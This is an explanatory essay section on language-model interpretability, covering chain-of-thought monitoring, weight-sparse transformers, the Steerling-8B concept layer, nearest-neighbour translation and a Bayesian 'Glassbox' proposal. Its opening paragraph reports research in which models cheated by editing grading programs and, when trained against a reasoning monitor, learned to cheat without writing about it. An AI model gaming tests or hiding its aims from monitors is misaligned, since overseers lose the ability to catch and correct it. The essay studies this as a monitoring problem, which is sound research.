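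The text can also be useful without being complete. If a model writes that it will cheat on a test by editing the grading program, a supervisor has good reason to check the program. The supervisor learns much less when the model writes nothing of the kind. Barez and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which monitoring the written reasoning exposed such cheating. But when the OpenAI researchers rewarded models in training for reasoning that looked innocent to the monitor, the models learned to cheat without writing about it. Monitoring therefore works best if developers do not train models to satisfy the monitor.

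### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

People's explanations are unreliable too. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their choices. A shopper may say she chose a product for its merits when something in her surroundings swayed her. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms were applying a double standard. In their view, we accept a person's decision if the reasons offered for it are good, without asking how the brain produced it, and we should require no more of an algorithm.

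Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, goes further and calls the demand for full transparency from language models a category error because, he argues, their decisions are spread over billions of parameters in which nobody can find coherent reasons. He would judge a model's stated reasons as a public justification and accept what he calls "sound confabulation". This suits some purposes. If a model recommends a treatment and cites the relevant guideline, a doctor can check the guideline whether or not the model used it in its computation. But Brophy's claim that the reasons cannot be found is too strong. Researchers found at least one of the reasons for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer when they changed that answer by exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the model.

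A good justification also doesn't show how the model will decide the next case. If Azure's service chose the feminine because of the word "charming", a grammatical defence of "danseuse" would not reveal that it might do the same with other professions. The same is true of a manager who gives respectable reasons for hiring only men, and in that case people examine the pattern of decisions instead of relying on the reasons.

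Barez and colleagues give three replies to the charge of a double standard. First, in important matters people's reasons are cross-examined and compared with documents, while users often accept a model's reasons without checking them. Second, training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text, but people are not normally trained to separate their thoughts from their words. Third, inspecting a model's activations violates nobody's rights, whereas probing a person's thoughts might.

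The point about inspection is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can still interpret only part of what they inspect. The point about cross-examination is stronger, and Karvonen and colleagues' experiments add to it. For a dollar or two, anyone who can run a model can have it decide the same case thirty more times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier runs. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model's stated reasons to pass this test, even though a court could not give it to a judge.

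## Can a language model be built to be readable?

Researchers mostly apply attribution methods, dictionaries and attribution graphs to networks that nobody trained to be readable. Rudin advised starting with a readable model instead, but none existed for translation or conversation. Several groups have since tried to build a readable language model, or at least one with a readable part.

### Removing most of the weights

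Even an accurate label for a neuron does not tell a reader which of its thousands of connections matter. A network with few connections would have fewer to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe training small transformers at OpenAI with most of the weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left.

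With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use many weights, so training favours representing each concept in a few places.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each. For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with everything else in the network frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, meaning it typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze the circuit instead and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, so the network depended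 on those parts.

### How one circuit closes a quotation

In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one. The published circuit for matching the quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotations because it is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another distinguishes the two kinds because it is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is always positive at the last token. The head therefore attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

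Suppose the query is 4, the opening mark has a key of 1, and ten other tokens have keys of 0. The opening mark then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10), or about 85 per cent of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head outputs about 0.85 or −0.85.

For this task, a reader can explain what every part of the circuit does and why the model wrote a double quotation mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some parts keep exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

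Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, so the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. An explanation that predicts new mistakes is better supported than one that only fits known examples. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

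This circuit is less tidy, however. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their account have 1,217 more. They also chose the circuits they interpreted by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

### The price of sparsity

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If the dense model took a day to train, the sparse one could take between three months and almost three years. The zeros among its weights save little time because the chips that run language models are built to multiply full tables of numbers.

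At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a leading model.

They have also tried using a sparse model to read a dense one. They train the two together with "bridges", small networks at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation type and carried the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach also relies on an imperfect copy.

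*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that the same is not true of dense models. Excluding zero weights matters because they are trivial to explain. If they counted, somebody could claim to have explained 99.9 per cent of the weights in a model where only one in a thousand is nonzero, without studying any of them.

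### Passing the output through named concepts

A concept bottleneck constrains the end of the computation rather than the weights. In the original design, which was for classifiers, a network first had to describe its input in named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A simple formula then turned those concepts into an answer.

The largest language model of this kind so far is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, promised that users could trace any token to the input, to concepts people understand and to the training data. The technical details are in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in June 2026. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a final vector h, which the concept layer rewrites as a sum:

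h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, combines the vectors of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, û, does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two leave out. The score of each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it divides exactly into the same parts. If the word "goal" gets 1.6 from the concept "sports", 0.6 from an unnamed concept and 0.3 from the remainder, its score is 2.5. Without "sports", it would be 0.9.

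Other language models supplied the names. One tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and another model then labelled some 11 billion passages of training text. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Training therefore uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

where each k is the concept's activation at one token. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. If the label is present, training pushes this figure towards 1. Two further penalties encourage the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, without repeating it.

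### How narrow is the bottleneck?

An earlier description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. When Guide Labs later tried this on a model of about a billion parameters, the model scored about 31 per cent on a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 36 per cent for a version with the remainder. The company therefore kept the remainder.

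With that decision, the three parts add up to exactly the vector that entered the layer, so the layer blocks no information. Instead, it itemises what the vector contains, with ε in the same role as the error nodes in an attribution graph. To encourage the model to use the concepts anyway, Guide Labs switches off parts of the remainder at random during training.

In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a word's score, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 1, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the share would be 87.5 per cent, although named concepts would make up only an eighth of the total. People can label some of the unnamed concepts afterwards, but that again means interpreting the model after training, which the design was meant to make unnecessary. Guide Labs' *Discovering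 Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one such concept for "you" in six languages and another for British spelling.

### When a concept carries more than its name

A named concept can also encode information that its name doesn't mention, a problem known as leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Removing the concept would still lower the score of "goal" by exactly the stated amount, but the name would be wrong, or at least incomplete, so an auditor who checked the list of concepts for gender would miss it.

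Leakage can arise because activations vary in degree. If the activation of "sports" were always near 0.71 in texts about men and near 0.74 in texts about women, later calculations could use the difference. Because the model is trained to predict words, it will tend to learn to use any such difference that improves its predictions.

Guide Labs' main defence against leakage is to replace the model's own activations with the correct labels for part of the training, since the labels contain nothing extra. In a small model, ending these replacements too early did not worsen predictions, but the match between each concept's name and the words it promoted fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Because there are no labels when people use the model, a final stage of training phases the replacements out. Steerling scored 3.77 at the end of training, which is reassuring about the names, but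 none of the company's four main measures tests for leakage directly. One direct test would be to try to predict gender from the "sports" activation alone.

*Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous forum post, raises the related worry that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts influencing its decisions. The model is built so that the concepts affect its scores, but an experiment gives the worry some support. When Guide Labs strengthened concepts inside the model after its main training, roughly a third of the less common ones never became active at any strength. After the company trained the model to respond to such changes, its steering scores improved.

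Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is trying to influence what a model learns without building in a fixed list of concepts. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on many texts that do arithmetic in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide each training update into labelled parts, so that developers can keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because the model learns to represent pirate speech in another way. Goodfire says that other methods work, but so far only for relatively simple behaviour. These methods also require developers to be able to read the model already.

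### What the concept layer costs

Steerling averages 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, about 10 per cent below the average of six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, and their scores range from 48.2 to 67.3. The models also differ in their data and design, so the gap cannot be attributed to the concept layer alone. For a cleaner comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer. It found that the layer reduced performance by a small, roughly fixed amount regardless of model size.

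The layer constrains only a small part of the model, which helps explain why it reduces performance so little. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers still computes the activation of "sports", and the named concepts do not explain how. If the Estonian translation network had included such a layer, its record might have listed "textiles" beside "silver thread". A reader would have learned that the network had treated the fish as something to do with sewing, but not why. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

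### Translating from examples

Steerling can also search its training text for passages that resemble its output and display them, but Guide Labs does not claim that these passages caused the output. Nearest-neighbour translation, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the examples it retrieves to compute the translation.

The method starts with an ordinary translation network and a collection of translated sentences. For every word of every translation, a program runs the network on the source sentence and the preceding words. It stores the resulting vector together with the word that came next. When the system translates something new, it looks up the stored vectors closest to its current one and mixes their words into its prediction:

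p(word) = λ × p(word | neighbours) + (1 − λ) × p(word | network)

Closer neighbours count for more, and λ sets how much the neighbours count altogether. Suppose the system has translated "Le chien noir dort" as far as "The black dog" and finds three neighbours. The closest, at distance 1, continued with "is". The other two, both at distance 2, continued with "is" and "sleeps". If each neighbour's weight is e to the power of minus its distance, "is" gets 79 per cent of the total weight. Suppose the network alone gives "is" 40 per cent and "sleeps" 60 per cent. With λ at 0.5, "is" has a combined probability of 59 per cent, so the system writes "is".

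A translator can look up the three sentences and see that they changed the outcome. This restores a kind of evidence that was lost when phrase tables fell out of use. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the method also improved a strong German-to-English system by 1.5 BLEU points without further training, but made translation about a hundred times slower.

But the system finds similar sentences by comparing the network's own vectors, which are themselves unexplained. If the Estonian network had retrieved sentences about sewing for a sentence about fish, a reader would have seen where "thread" came from, but not why the network placed the two subjects close together. The remaining 1 − λ of the probability comes from the network without any examples.

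### A readable model on top

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes leaving the language model as it is but having a separate component make the decision. In its Glassbox Framework, a language model reads documents and a Bayesian network draws the conclusions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each arrow has probabilities attached, so anyone can see which facts bear on which others. Experts would draw up the network before the system handled any cases.

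His example is a hypothetical application for a state benefit. In the diagram, four conditions lead to eligibility: employment status, income, residence and record of contributions. The language model reads the applicant's file and reports with high confidence that she is unemployed, but also finds weak signs of a regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict and prompts the language model to recheck the evidence of income. On the second reading, the model no longer finds these signs, and the network gives eligibility a probability of 0.87.

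Leonelli wants the network to use each of the language model's readings to shift a probability, not to accept it as certain. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants are unemployed, and the language model is eight times as likely to report that an applicant is unemployed when this is true as when it is false. Such a report raises the odds from 3:7 to 24:7, so the probability becomes 77 per cent rather than 100. Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable figure like "eight times" from a language model, whose output probabilities concern words, not facts about applicants.

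The applicant could contest a particular condition, for example by showing that the system had missed six months of contributions. That comes close to what the EU's Court of Justice wanted for the customer who failed a credit check. Because the conditions are the actual steps of the decision, they also give the applicant more than a list of influential words could.

The framework moves the opacity to the step that turns the file into variables, which Leonelli calls unsolved. The same fact may appear as a plain statement, a denial or a hint in a bank record, and some legally important ideas may not fit into a variable at all. He warns that a system that regularly misses the relevant wording could learn a relationship backwards, and that the diagram would not show the error. The consistency check catches only readings that conflict. If the language model misread an old contract as current,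 it might report both a job and an income, which would be consistent in the Bayesian network. The neat record could then make the mistake more convincing than a bare answer would.

Moving the opaque part of a model elsewhere is still useful when the variables are few and have plain meanings, because a clerk can check four conditions against a file. Translation can't be checked this way because it doesn't reduce to a short list of conditions.

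### Which parts become readable?

| Design | Structural transparency | Decision rationale | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Yes, for a few circuits | Yes, on very simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Concept layer | Only for the last step | Which concepts favoured a word, but not why they were active | 8 billion parameters |
| Nearest-neighbour translation | No | The examples behind part of each prediction | Ordinary translation networks |
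| Glassbox Framework | Only for the Bayesian network | From variables to decision, but not from text to variables | A proposal |

Only weight sparsity makes the inner layers easier to read, and it is the furthest from practical use. Cohere's translation model is 27 times the size of Steerling and has thousands of times as many weights as the sparse models have nonzero weights. None of the four designs gives structural transparency at that scale.

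Partial rationales are more feasible. The owner of a large model could add a concept layer or a store of examples, since both need only the final vectors. The Glassbox Framework needs no access to the model's internals, so a public authority could in principle use it with a commercial model whose weights are secret. Gao and colleagues suggest coupling a sparse model to a leading one for just one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything the leading model does would cost too much.
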